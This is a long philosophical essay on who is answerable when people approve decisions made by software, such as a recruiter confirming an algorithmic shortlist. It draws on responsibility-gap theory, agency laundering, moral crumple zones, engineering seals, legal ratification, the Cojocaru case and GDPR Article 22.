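Kiener's argument builds on David Owens's account of promising. Owens thinks promises are binding because we have an interest in having authority over what others owe us. If a friend promises me a lift, I can hold him to it or let him off. I couldn't do either if I only knew he was planning to drive that way. Kiener argues that people who suffer harm have a similar interest. The fourth applicant would like an explanation, but he also has an interest in the recruiter owing him one, so that he can insist on it or tell her not to bother. Otherwise,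 he has no authority over whether anyone deals with the harm. People involved in the harm have an interest too, because they may want to be able to give him that authority.

One could object that if the applicant's interest is so important, it should oblige the recruiter to explain even if she doesn't write a letter. Kiener replies that my neighbour may badly want me to be obliged to paint his house, but that doesn't oblige me to. He accepts that people's needs can sometimes create a duty to help them, but doubts that this duty would include an apology. He thinks people who aren't responsible for something can say they are sorry it happened, but can't genuinely apologise for it.

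Kiener's argument shows that this power would be useful, but not quite that we have it. It would also be useful if we could forgive people on behalf of the dead. A sceptic could say that the recruiter has only the ordinary power to promise. She can promise to explain how she made the decision, to look into the fault and to write again by the end of the month, and the applicant can then hold her to it. That covers most of what Kiener wants, but not the apology, because promising to apologise for something doesn't make a person responsible for it. So the test of Kiener's proposal is whether a faultless person's declaration can turn "I'm sorry this happened to you" into "I'm sorry I did this to you".

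### The lorry driver

Bernard Williams gave the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Anyone who hears about it will be sad, but Williams noticed that we expect the driver to feel something more, which he called agent-regret. It is a painful wish that he himself had not done it, and the driver can feel it while knowing that he drove as carefully as anyone could.

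Kiener uses the example to argue that the driver is responsible for the death, as well as being right to feel terrible about it. On his account of strict moral answerability, two conditions are enough to make a person answerable for harm:

- The person caused the harm.
- The person had an obligation beforehand to guard against harm of that kind.

The driver caused the death, and everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against accidents. Although he fulfilled that obligation, he still owes the parents an answer if they ask what happened and whether he was paying attention. If he shows that he took proper care, they have no grounds for blaming him.

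To support this, Kiener borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If I have a reason to take my children to the beach today and I don't, the same reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or making it up to them in some other way. The driver had a reason to keep the child safe. He can no longer do that, and the next best thing is to face the parents and treat them as people to whom he owes something. Kiener doesn't claim to have proved that this makes the driver responsible, only that it best explains what we expect of him.

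David Shoemaker disagrees, because he thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and nothing about the driver's judgment led to the child's death. Perhaps he could accept that the driver should visit the parents but deny that this is a form of responsibility. The disagreement would then be only partly about words, because a driver who is responsible owes the parents an answer, whereas one who is merely kind might not.

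If Kiener is right, the careful recruiter was answerable before she wrote her letter. She helped to cause the fourth applicant's rejection by confirming the first name, and her job obliged her to guard against unfair rejections. The same goes for Herbert, the HR manager who unknowingly followed a biased recommendation to reject April. Even if he wasn't to blame for discriminating against her, he could still owe her an answer for it, because he had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. That seems better than telling her it had nothing to do with him.

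The second condition also limits what a person is answerable for. A recruiter has to treat applicants fairly, but she has no duty to save them from disappointment. If three applicants were equally good and she fairly chose one, she doesn't owe the other two an apology for causing them to lose.

On this view, the letter isn't what makes her answerable, but it could still be useful. Dozens of people may have contributed to the ranking, and the applicant might not know which of them to ask. A letter with her name on it gives him someone to write to, and it can make a vague duty to respond definite.

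### What a decent person would take on

Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, changes the lorry driver's story slightly. Two drivers have put off having their brakes checked. One gets home safely, but a child runs out in front of the other, and he kills her. The drivers were equally careless, and Wolf thinks they deserve equal blame. Yet we would find it disturbing if the driver who killed the child felt no worse than the one who got home safely, and almost as strange if the one who got home safely had nightmares for weeks about a child he had never met.

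She imagines the driver who killed the child saying that he should have had the brakes checked, but that thousands of people are just as careless every day and he is no worse than they are. The problem is that he treats the death as having little to do with him, even though he may be right about all of this and may blame himself exactly as much as he deserves.

Wolf concludes that he lacks a virtue that has no name. A person with this virtue is willing to answer for what she does, and when harm results, she takes a broad view of what counts as her doing. She offers to pay for a vase she broke even if it isn't clear that it was her fault. The virtue resembles generosity, because she gives more than others could justly demand. But we might be puzzled if a guest who only watched the vase fall offered to pay. Wolf thinks we expect the offer from the person who broke it because we want people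 to accept that they affect one another in ways they can't fully control.

Her examples of everyday luck include people in offices who sign off on things they ought to stop. Suppose two recruiters both confirm the first name on every list without reading the files. One is lucky, and all her new employees are excellent. The other turns down the best applicant because of an error she would have noticed if she had opened his file. They deserve equal blame for their carelessness, but only the unlucky one has a rejected applicant to write to. We should think badly of her if she told him that her colleague was just as careless.

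The careful recruiter is blameless, but she should write to him too. On Wolf's view, she should because a decent person would, and on Kiener's, because she owes it to him. If she never writes, Wolf can call her cold, but it is less clear that the applicant can insist on a reply.

David Enoch's *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* offers a way to combine the two ideas by placing events at different distances from a person's agency. A person is responsible for her own actions whatever she says about them. At the other extreme, nobody alive today can become responsible for Thomas Jefferson's ownership of slaves by declaring that they are. Enoch calls the area in between the penumbra of agency. It may include the actions of one's young children or one's country, and the uncontrolled consequences of one's own actions. People aren't responsible for these things until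 they take responsibility for them, but Enoch thinks they may have a duty to do so.

The lorry driver can have a duty to take responsibility for the death without already being responsible for it, just as a man can have a duty to invite his sister to his wedding when he hasn't yet invited her. Enoch can therefore say that a driver who shrugs off the death is failing in a duty, without saying that bad luck made him responsible for killing a child. The driver's duty does depend on luck, as many duties do. For example, only someone who happens to be near a pond has a duty to pull out a man drowning in it.

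The recruiter's confirmation is her own act whether or not she admits it. The order of the names on her list is probably in the penumbra, because she chose to rely on it and it took effect through her. If the same fault cost someone a job at a company she has never heard of, that is much closer to the case of Jefferson's slaves, and a letter from her would only confuse him. Kiener finds the idea of a penumbra vague, and says instead that people can take responsibility only if they were involved in developing or using the system. But involvement is also a matter of degree. A colleague who recommended the software over lunch was slightly involved, and it isn't obvious whether he could take responsibility for the rejection or would just be interfering.

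### After the bad hire

Whether the letter made the recruiter answerable or acknowledged that she already was, the fourth applicant can now ask several things of her. She should tell him how she made the decision, including that she didn't compare his file with the others, and what she had done to check the software. She should say what the fault was, or find out. If she apologises, it should be for rejecting him, not for "any inconvenience". She can't give him a job that somebody else has, but she can interview him for the next one and look for other people the fault affected. She should also change how she works, perhaps by reading the first five files before she confirms anything.

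An apology can sound like a confession, which may make careful people reluctant to offer one. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* argues that we should find ways to respond to accidental harm without blaming the person who caused it, and suggests that restorative justice, in which the people affected meet to discuss what should happen next, might help. The applicant could accept the recruiter's apology and tell her he doesn't think it was her fault.

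But the letter can't give her reasons she didn't have when she chose. She can still defend only her trust in the list. Even if the supplier now explains how the software ranked the list, that won't give her grounds for a choice she has already made.

*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a radiologist who suspects that a patient's tumour is malignant. Software with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has perhaps disagreed with the software several times before and been wrong, so he defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. The radiologist can at least tell the family that he suspected cancer, why he suspected it, and why he didn't trust his suspicion. This would be dreadful to hear, but it is a full answer. The recruiter has less to say because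 she formed no opinion of her own to set aside.

Lang and colleagues think that clinicians, hospitals and developers should each voluntarily take on some responsibility in such cases, even though they aren't to blame. They call this "forced supererogation". Supererogation means doing more than duty requires, and it is "forced" here because anyone who does only their duty will do something wrong, though not blameworthy. That is a strange combination, and Enoch's idea of a duty to take responsibility seems a simpler way of saying that the radiologist shouldn't just go home.

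The recruiter could also go back and form an opinion now. Hobbes allowed that a man who had lost his reason could become the author of what his guardian had done for him if he recovered and judged it reasonable. The law has a similar idea, called ratification. If the recruiter reads all the files and honestly concludes that the first applicant looked better, she can defend the choice from then on, though her new reasons still wouldn't be the ones she acted on. She also has a motive to find that she was right, so it would be better to have a colleague read the files without knowing whom she had hired. In this case, she finds that the fourth applicant was clearly better, so she can honestly say only that she confirmed a choice she would not have made.

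### Cheap words and forced words

If the recruiter can make herself responsible with one sentence, the sentence can still matter despite being easy to say. Promises are just as easy to make, and they bind people who never meant to keep them. If she writes the letter and then ignores the applicant's questions, he has a new complaint against her in addition to the old one. *Moral Entanglement* distinguishes assuming an obligation from fulfilling it. This helps to explain why it annoys us when a politician takes full responsibility for a disaster and then carries on as before, since he has assumed an obligation and seems to think that he has nothing left to do.

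This reply works only if somebody can tell whether she has kept her word. That is easier with a specific promise, such as "I will reread your file by Friday," than with "I take full responsibility," which could mean almost anything. A rejected applicant may also have a good claim to an explanation but no way to get it from a company that stops answering his letters.

A declaration can also shield other people from questions. If a manager announces that the mistake was hers and that everyone should now move on, nobody may ask the supplier why the fault went unnoticed. Kiener restricts the power to take responsibility by declaring it to people who were involved, partly because an outsider's declaration could distract attention from those who ought to come forward, but an insider's can do the same. He also suggests that, where a group shares responsibility, one member might take over the main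 responsibility from the rest. This would help the applicant to know whom to ask, but it could give the others an excuse for saying nothing. It would be safer if taking responsibility added one person who had to answer for the decision without releasing anyone else.

Pressure is a more serious problem. Suppose the company adds a box to the recruiter's screen labelled "I take full responsibility for this decision", and she can't confirm a name until she ticks it. Threats can invalidate promises and consent, so if taking responsibility is a similar power, a forced declaration shouldn't bind her either. Champagne and Tonkens agree that a forced declaration wouldn't bind the commander. But they also make accepting blame a condition of the commander's job, and Kiener thinks some jobs could require people to accept answerability. People accept conditions like this when they become doctors or judges,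 and we don't usually say anyone forced them.

The difference probably lies in what the person knew and could refuse when she took the job, and what she got in return. Champagne and Tonkens describe an exchange in which the commander gains the prestige of high office and gives up some of her freedom. The recruiter gains nothing from the box. It appeared after she had taken the job, and she can't easily refuse to tick it because she has rent to pay. The company may have added it mainly so that it could name her as responsible later. If she ticks it forty times a day, she probably isn't exercising a normative power each time.

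An employer can reasonably ask her, like anyone who does the job, to answer for how she reviews the names. That is much less demanding than asking her to accept blame. But she can't owe an explanation she is unable to give. If the supplier won't disclose the weights, ticking the box can't oblige her to explain them, though it can oblige her to say that she doesn't know them and to name the people who do.

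A conscientious recruiter may also take on too much without any pressure from the company. Wolf says her nameless virtue means offering the right amount to the right person, and that taking responsibility for ever more distant harms isn't always better. If the recruiter apologises to every rejected applicant for every fault in software she didn't build, she will have little time to read the files.

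## Who answers for what the reviewer did not judge, and does anyone need to?

Suppose the recruiter uses the software that learned a weight of 0.55 for experience from her predecessors' decisions, although none of them had used that weight. She confirms applicant B, and applicant A asks why he lost. She can answer for relying on the list, but perhaps nobody can defend 0.55 as the right weight for this job.

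### The argument for a gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. A learning machine can change its own rules while people are using it.
3. So neither its makers nor its users can predict and control everything it does.
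4. The machine itself can't be responsible.
5. So when it does harm that nobody could predict or control, nobody is responsible.

One of his examples is a lift that adapts to how people use it and then leaves an executive stranded and late for a meeting. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, summarise his view as a dilemma in which we either give up learning machines or accept that no person will be responsible for what they do.

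The argument is weaker if the recruiter's software stopped learning before the company bought it, because the supplier could have run thousands of invented applications through it and seen what it rewarded. The tests would have shown that experience counted for 0.55, but A's problem would remain because nobody would have decided that it should count for that much.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think there are four gaps. There may be nobody to blame for a harm, which is the gap Matthias had in mind. People who use opaque software may be unable to explain their decisions to each other. Citizens may be unable to get an explanation from a public agency. And the people who build or use a system may not notice, or not act on, their duty to prevent harm. A large bureaucracy can produce the same gaps without a machine that learns. The distinction is useful for A, who might find somebody to blame, such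 as a supplier who skipped the tests, but nobody who can tell him why experience should count for 0.55.

### Do we already have what we need?

Some philosophers reply that Matthias asks for too much control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He couldn't control the car at that moment, but he knew he might have a seizure and chose to drive, so he is responsible. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon, knowing that such weapons sometimes kill civilians, is in the same position. By this reasoning, the company is responsible for A's rejection if the ranking was wrong, because anyone who buys hiring software ought to know that it sometimes ranks people wrongly.

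This is convincing about reckless people but less so about careful ones. Surgeons also take risks knowingly, and when a patient dies after a well-performed operation, we don't usually think the surgeon is a fair candidate for punishment. Yet the chapter defines a morally responsible person as exactly that. It also concedes that there may be a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. A company that answers for the risk of a bad ranking has still not judged how much experience should count.

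Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap for a different reason. According to Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), he follows P. F. Strawson, whose son devised the Basic Argument. The elder Strawson held that our practices of holding one another responsible, such as resenting what people do, determine who is responsible. Tigard adds that these practices are flexible and involve more than blame, so we can adapt them to new technology without leaving a gap. Other sceptics, among whom Kiener counts Peter Königs, think a gap would be harmless even if it existed.

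Oimann and Tollon take no side on whether responsibility gaps exist. They think people in this debate talk past each other because they disagree on an older question, whether being responsible or holding someone responsible comes first. Writers who start from capacities such as control look for someone who had them and report a gap if they find nobody, while those who start from our practices of holding people responsible see a practical problem of adjustment. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who started from practices and believed in the gap.

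They also mention a worry about starting from practices. If most people began to hold small children responsible, the children would not become responsible, so the reaction has to be fitting as well as common. The hospital experiment gives some support to this worry, because participants blamed the nurse about as much whether or not the system met the conditions for meaningful human control. Under our existing practices, we may often blame someone without blaming the right person. We could start expecting suppliers to answer for the weights their software learns, but whether that would be fair depends on what the supplier did, such as which past decisions it chose to have the software imitate.

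### Too many people to ask

Kiener thinks the real difficulty is too many answerable people rather than a gap. On his account of strict answerability, a person is answerable for a harm if she contributed to it and had a duty to guard against it. If A's rejection was unfair, those answerable could include the engineers who trained the software, whoever chose the past decisions for it to learn from, the testers, the head of personnel who bought it, and the recruiter. None of them needs to have written the weight, so of all these replies, Kiener's works best when nobody wrote the function.

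Kiener denies that each person's responsibility shrinks as the number of people grows. He follows Michael Zimmerman, who says that responsibility is not like a pie. Suppose two assassins shoot the same man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither can excuse himself by saying that the other was shooting too. Kiener thinks both are still answerable for the whole death if it took both bullets to kill the man, because a death can't be divided. A smaller contribution may weaken someone's obligation to answer, but it doesn't remove it. However, people who would have caused the harm only if someone else hadn't are not answerable for it. A colleague who would have confirmed B if the recruiter had been ill owes A nothing on that account.

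So many people are answerable that A can't question all of them, and Kiener thinks it would be arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few. If one of them takes responsibility, she in effect gives A permission to hold her to it, and he no longer has to single anyone out. But even if nobody volunteers, his choice need not be arbitrary. Kiener allows that it may be appropriate to approach the people with the most responsibility first, so A could reasonably start with the head of personnel, who chose the software, and leave alone the engineer who repaired its login page.

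The answers may still disappoint the applicant. The engineer will say that she trained the software carefully, the tester that he looked for bias and found none, and the head of personnel that she compared three suppliers before she bought it. Kiener would accept these as answers, since he thinks it can be enough to say that you did your best and failed for reasons beyond your control. But none of them is a reason to give experience a weight of 0.55. Nobody judged whether that weight was right, and finding more people to answer for the hire won't change that. The company can only make that judgment now, and if the head of personnel examines the weight and decides to keep it, she will be able to defend it to the next applicant.

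### Agency laundering

When so many people are involved, an organisation can also hide its own part. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham compare one way of doing this to money laundering, in which criminals mix illegal cash with the takings of an honest business. Their simplest example is the head of a university department who wants to abolish a subject without facing the anger of the people who teach it. She has the power to abolish it herself, but instead she appoints a committee of people she knows want to get rid of it, then says the committee decided.

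More generally, someone launders their agency when five things are true:

- They are morally responsible for some area of decisions.
- They ensure that something or someone else, such as a committee or a piece of software, helps to cause what happens there.
- They suggest that this other thing has morally relevant qualities, such as being neutral or reliable.
- By doing so, they obscure how much they themselves caused.
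- As a result, they fail to give a proper account of what happened.

In a variation, the head expects any committee to abolish the subject, but she hands over the decision because she believes departments should govern themselves. She has to account only for setting up the committee, so she isn't laundering anything.

Rubel and colleagues think that the school district in Houston did launder its agency. The district, which was responsible for hiring and firing, used software called EVAAS to score teachers by their pupils' test results, and let low scores influence whom it fired. It defended the software as a reliable measure of pupils' progress, which it may have been. But a class's progress is different from its teacher's contribution to it, and the American Statistical Association had pointed out in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on such test scores. So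 the district was telling teachers it had fired them for being ineffective when the scores couldn't show that they were. By praising the software for measuring progress, the district diverted attention from its own choice to fire people based on the scores. Teachers couldn't easily check their scores either, because recalculating one meant recalculating them all.

A Wisconsin judge also relied on a score when he sentenced a man named Loomis. It came from COMPAS, software that estimates the risk of reoffending. Like the district, the judge was responsible for the decision, gave the software some influence over it and implied that the software was useful and fair. But he also gave reasons of his own, including conduct that Loomis had admitted and his behaviour under earlier supervision. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because these other factors supported it, but prohibited judges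 from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone, or for how long. Loomis could disagree with the reasons, but he knew what they were and that they were the judge's own. For Rubel and colleagues, this is why the judge wasn't laundering his agency.

Rubel and colleagues admit that the judge might have thought of his reasons only after seeing the score. If so, his reasons would have hidden the software's influence. A recruiter who sees B at the top of the list and then writes a paragraph about B's strengths could easily do the same without realising it. But if the judge had thought hard about the case and written only that he agreed with the score, Rubel and colleagues would say that he had laundered his agency, because nobody could have told what he had contributed.

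In A's case, the company would be laundering its agency if it told him only that an objective system had compared the applicants. If it told him that it had chosen to copy its past recruiters, why, and who had made that choice, he would know what to object to. The supplier may also be tempted to say that the algorithm found the weight by itself and nobody could have foreseen it. Rubel and colleagues warn that people can launder their agency by appealing to a responsibility gap, as a toymaker might if it failed to test a toy and then blamed a child's injury on an opaque learning process.

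### When the recruiter becomes a scapegoat

An organisation can also avoid blame by shifting it onto a person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) quotes a warning that Karen Yeung wrote for the Council of Europe. Yeung feared that people who supervise such systems would be reluctant to intervene, and that developers and organisations would make scapegoats of these supervisors, who had only partial control.

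A company can combine this with laundering by telling applicants that its software is objective and telling a court that a person approved every hire.

The public may accept this. John Danaher has argued that people strongly want to punish someone for serious harm, even if nobody deserves it, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that this desire may lead people to look for a scapegoat. The recruiter is an easy choice because her name is on the form.

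However, A can fairly blame her for not opening A's file if she had time and couldn't be bothered. She becomes a scapegoat if the company blames her for something she couldn't have known or changed, such as the 0.55. She can also become one when she is at fault, if the company treats her fault as the whole explanation. Suppose her manager allowed her four minutes for each shortlist and praised whoever finished first. Her carelessness doesn't excuse the manager, and blaming her alone would let him carry on as before.

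If a careful recruiter in her place, with the same four minutes and the same screen, would probably have confirmed B too, firing her won't protect the next applicant. The company needs to change the software or the schedule.

### Might a gap be a good thing?

So far it has seemed bad for A to have nobody to hold responsible. In *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) assume for the sake of argument that such gaps exist, and argue that they have some value.

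Munch and colleagues imagine a government deciding whether officials or software should handle applications for financial aid. Both would make the same number and kinds of mistakes, so either way some people would lose money they were owed. But if officials make the decisions, some of them will be responsible for wronging these people, which is bad for the officials. They may lose their jobs or feel guilty. The philosopher Victor Tadros argues that being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for a person even without such effects, and Munch and colleagues adapt an example of his to show why. A parent learns that her daughter Anna and someone called Dora are in hospital after a fight in which one attacked the other, who only defended herself. The parent will hope that Anna wasn't the attacker, and she would have reason to hope so even if both had died and nobody else would ever find out.

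Munch and colleagues apply this to two racists in a personnel department who reject Black applicants. One enjoys it and the other does it out of habit. Neither feels bad about it, but on this view their lives are going worse because of what they do. Replacing them with software would therefore be good for them, whether or not they could see it.

Someone could object that software would also deprive officials of the good of making right decisions. Munch and colleagues reply that avoiding wrong may matter more. Suppose that each correct decision is worth 10 points and each wrong one loses 10. Someone who screens two applications correctly scores 20. So does someone who screens four, gets three right and rejects the other applicant out of racial prejudice. Munch and colleagues think it natural to prefer being the person who screened two. That seems right, but the example is persuasive mostly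 because the mistake involves prejudice. If the mistake had been a misread date, it would be much less clear that screening two was better than screening four, and many mistakes in an aid office are probably of this kind.

If the company trains the replacement software on the two racists' past decisions, the software will probably keep rejecting Black applicants. The racists would do no further wrong by rejecting people, but the applicants would be no better off and would no longer have two people to accuse.

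Munch and colleagues can fairly reply that they offer only one reason to welcome gaps, which other reasons may outweigh. They can agree that the government should choose officials if the applicants need somebody to hold responsible. But then their argument settles the choice only when the people affected have little need for somebody to answer for the decision, and people who have wrongly lost financial aid do need that.

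The argument doesn't support the recruiter's present job either. The software does most of the judging, but she still confirms every hire and so risks being responsible for wrongdoing. The company could spare her that risk only by taking her out of the process.

### Someone to bear the weight

Susienka thinks that taking people out of some decisions would wrong those affected, even if the software always reached the same conclusion as human experts. She has in mind decisions with very high stakes, in which someone already has a duty to the person concerned. A judge owes the defendant justice and respect, a doctor owes the patient care, and citizens have duties to one another. She argues that people in these positions owe the others what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, the respect due to anyone simply as a human moral agent. To show it, somebody has to "bear the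 moral weight" of the decision by endorsing this judgment for this person, knowing what it will mean for that person's life. A judge who reads out a sentence that software has produced hasn't endorsed it in this way.

Susienka thinks the people who hand over these decisions lose something too. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to the man in front of her may start to wonder whether it is a good law. If software applies it, fewer people will have reason to ask that question. Susienka borrows from John Dewey the idea that a democracy needs citizens who feel effectively responsible for their society, and fears that they will stop feeling this if machines make more of their decisions.

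Part of her case is that software judges people by statistics about others who resemble them, when each person deserves a judgment of their own case. This is less persuasive than the rest, because a good doctor who tells a patient what to expect also relies on what happened to other patients. The patient would have a better complaint if the doctor never checked whether he differed from those patients.

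One reply to Susienka is that we can honour people's dignity without finding anybody responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* points out that a funeral affirms a dead soldier's value even if nobody is to blame for his death. This answers people who want someone to punish. But Susienka wants someone to take up the decision before it takes effect, even when it is correct, and a ceremony afterwards can't replace that.

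Accuracy is a more serious difficulty for Susienka. Suppose software gets 95 per cent of cases right and a judge working alone gets 85 per cent right. Out of 1,000 defendants, the software would wrong 50 and the judge 150. Wronging 100 more people so that somebody can feel the weight of each decision is hard to defend as a form of respect. She accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that people who have suffered from biased courts may prefer it. She wants the public to decide when to use it, and to recognise that something is lost even when using it is the right choice.

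She could also say that bearing the weight of a decision doesn't require a person to overrule the software. A judge could study the defendant's case, find that the software's conclusion fits it, and tell him the decision face to face as her own. However, Susienka doubts that the power to override the software is enough, because people feel pressure to go along with it and will rarely use that power.

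Her argument applies less strongly to the recruiter, who usually doesn't know the applicants and whose rejections seldom change a life the way a prison sentence does. A would probably be content with a reason he could check, and might find it odd if the recruiter agonised over him.

It applies much better to a young patient who waits for a liver in the UK and whose score never brings her an offer. The surgeons who accept livers for other people don't decide that she should wait. Neither does her own doctor, though he can tell her that she is still on the list. She may die without anyone ever having looked at her case and judged that others should go first. The appeals process that the draft review recommends could give her someone who makes that judgment. That person might follow the formula almost every time, since it may well save more lives than individual doctors would, but would have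 to tell her why following it was right in her case.

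## How do professions and the law treat people who approve what they did not write?

Engineers, judges and company directors often sign work that other people did. Most of the rules about when they may do so predate AI. These rules cover whether the signer must have written the work, what she must have understood about it, and what her signature commits her to, all of which the recruiter's confirmation leaves unclear.

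### The engineer's seal

In the United States, a licensed engineer may put her seal on the plans for a building or bridge only if she was in "responsible charge" of the work. According to *Responsible Charge*, a position statement of the National Society of Professional Engineers, the model law for American licensing boards defines this as direct control and personal supervision. The engineer doesn't have to draw anything, but she has to take part from conception to completion and either make the engineering decisions herself or direct and control the people who make them. Reviewing finished drawings isn't enough if she wasn't involved in the design.

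By this standard, an engineer who spent a week checking a stranger's plans and found every calculation correct still couldn't seal them. Checking them isn't enough because a drawing shows the size of a beam, but not the soil test that nobody ordered or the safer layout that nobody considered. The recruiter has the same problem, because her shortlist doesn't show the applicants it excludes.

The states describe responsible charge differently. The Alabama Administrative Code requires the engineer to have made the decisions on technical matters of policy and design, and to have used her own judgment in every engineering matter in the plans. *Responsible Charge*, in the Oregon Administrative Rules, lists things she should have done, such as establishing the method of work, setting up quality controls and correcting errors. Under a notice in the Florida Administrative Register, she should also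 personally know the technical abilities of the people doing the work, and be able to say how much control she had and how she used it. North Carolina's updated rule requires full professional knowledge as well as control, according to the state's licensing board (NCBELS, 2024).

An engineer whose firm uses AI to design a roof could probably meet most of these requirements if she chose the method, set the software's limits, tested its designs as they developed and found out where it tends to go wrong. She couldn't meet them if she first saw the design when it was finished. The head of personnel at the recruiter's company comes closest to being in responsible charge of the software, because she decided what it should predict and studied its failures, but she hasn't looked at the applicants. The recruiter can look at them, but only after the software has ranked them. If shortlists needed a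 seal, perhaps neither of them would be qualified to apply it.

These rules are strict, but they don't require the engineer to have written her standards. Building codes set how much snow a roof must bear and how large a margin of safety to leave. The margin is a value judgment, since a larger one makes collapse less likely and the building more expensive. She does have to notice when a figure doesn't suit her building, for instance because a higher roof next door will drop its snow onto this one. The strict thesis holds that a responsible person must also have judged which standards apply. If this means judging that the code fits the case, engineers already work by something like it. The thesis is stricter than the engineering profession only if it requires the engineer to have chosen the code.

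Whether work needs a professional in charge can depend on how people will use the result. Under NCEES's *Model Rules* (2022), which American licensing boards can adopt, a private firm doesn't need a surveyor to make a general map for guiding motorists. But if a map or database will determine where someone's land ends, a professional surveyor has to make it or be in responsible charge of it. Similarly, who was in charge of a ranking of applicants matters much more if the ranking decides who gets the job than if the recruiter uses the same ranking only to choose which file to read first.

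An engineer's signature means more than that she reviewed the work. Alabama's definition of responsible charge includes legal responsibility for the work, and it requires that clients can reasonably presume the engineer they hired is the one providing the service. People who drive over a bridge can't check the calculations, so they need the seal as assurance that someone competent was making the decisions throughout.

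### Approving a deal afterwards

Ratification is almost the opposite case, because the person who ratifies an agreement has by definition not made it, and nobody expects her to have supervised the bargaining. If an agent makes an agreement without authority, as Hobbes's servant did when he overpaid for a horse, the person he claimed to represent can still adopt it. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* quotes a definition of ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". The act then has the same effect as if the agent had been authorised from the start.

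A person who ratifies an agent's acts, by approving them afterward, has to know what she is approving. Under the Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, an instruction that American federal judges can give to juries, she is liable only if she made a conscious decision to approve the acts, with full knowledge of all relevant events. Similarly, under section 4.06 of the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, a ratification doesn't bind a person who was unaware of material facts about the original act. She also can't ratify by saying that she approves of whatever the agent has been doing, because her approval has to specify the conduct.

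This requirement is stricter than the one for authority given in advance, which can be quite general. The difference makes sense because the details of a bargain can be known only after the agent has struck it. The recruiter confirms a ranking that already exists, so in this respect she is more like someone who ratifies a bargain than someone who authorizes an agent in advance.

However, the word "material" makes the condition easier to meet than it sounds. American courts have distinguished facts that substantially affect whether someone is bound, and to what, from facts that affect only whether the bargain is good. A director who approves the purchase of a steel building, knowing its location, price and instalment dates, can't escape the contract later by saying she didn't know it was overpriced.

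The recruiter knows the new employee's name, the job and the salary. If this were a case of ratification, she would know the material facts even if she had no idea why the software put this applicant first. The weight of 0.7 for experience affects whether the hire is a good one, but not what the company has agreed to. The law of ratification is about whether the company has to honour the contract. It does not require the recruiter to know why the company preferred this applicant, which is what a rejected applicant wants to know.

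A person can also ratify an act without knowing the material facts, if she knew enough to make a reasonable person investigate and approved it without investigating. The Restatement treats her as having accepted the risk of not knowing. Many people would say something similar about the recruiter who deleted the report on the software's weaknesses without reading it.

Strictly, she can't ratify anything the software did. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which the agent agrees to act on the other's behalf, and software can't agree to anything. The comparison with ratification is still useful for showing what people need to know before they approve something.

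### The judge who copied

A trial judge in British Columbia copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs in his judgment from the written arguments of the plaintiffs' lawyers, without saying so. The plaintiffs were a mother, whose uterus ruptured while she was in hospital with a high-risk pregnancy, and her son, who suffered permanent brain damage. They had sued the hospital, a nurse and three doctors. The judge found all five liable and awarded about 4 million dollars.

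The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial because it wasn't satisfied that the trial judge had considered the evidence independently. One of its judges dissented, and the Supreme Court of Canada agreed in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al* (2013) that the copying was no reason to set the decision aside. The Supreme Court called judicial copying a long-standing practice, but discouraged doing it so extensively or without attribution. In its view, copying makes a judgment unfair only if it would lead a sensible, well-informed observer to think that the judge hadn't considered the case and decided it independently.

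The trial judge passed this test. He did not accept everything the family's lawyers argued, discussed several of the issues, stated his final conclusions in his own words, and awarded a different sum from the one they requested. Comparable evidence for the recruiter would be that she sometimes departed from the list and could say why. This evidence would be imperfect, since people can depart from a list at random, but her reasons would help show whether she had thought about the applicants.

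The judge's case differs from the recruiter's in two important ways. The judge copied arguments, which he could read, test against the evidence and reject. A recruiter who copies a ranking adopts a conclusion that comes without arguments, so she has to find the reasons elsewhere. The judge had also heard both sides, whereas an applicant whose file the recruiter never opened has, in effect, not been heard.

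The judge also benefited from the Canadian courts' presumption that a judge is impartial and has done the job properly unless the other side shows otherwise. That presumption is reasonable for people who have sworn an oath and whose written reasons a higher court can examine. It would be much less reasonable for the Cigna doctors who signed denials in batches, and it probably shouldn't apply to a recruiter who confirms lists all day without recording anything.

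The Supreme Court decided that the judgment was the judge's own, but found much of it wrong. He had misunderstood the evidence about one doctor, for example, and the nurse's alleged slowness couldn't have caused the injury, because nobody could have delivered the baby in time to prevent it. The court dismissed the claims against the nurse, the hospital and two of the doctors. The remaining doctor had to pay because she had not properly explained the risk of a rupture to the mother. So a judgment can be the judge's own, in the sense that matters to the parties, even if he copied most of it and got most of it wrong.

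### A score that counts as a decision

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract. A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person approve whatever the software produces.

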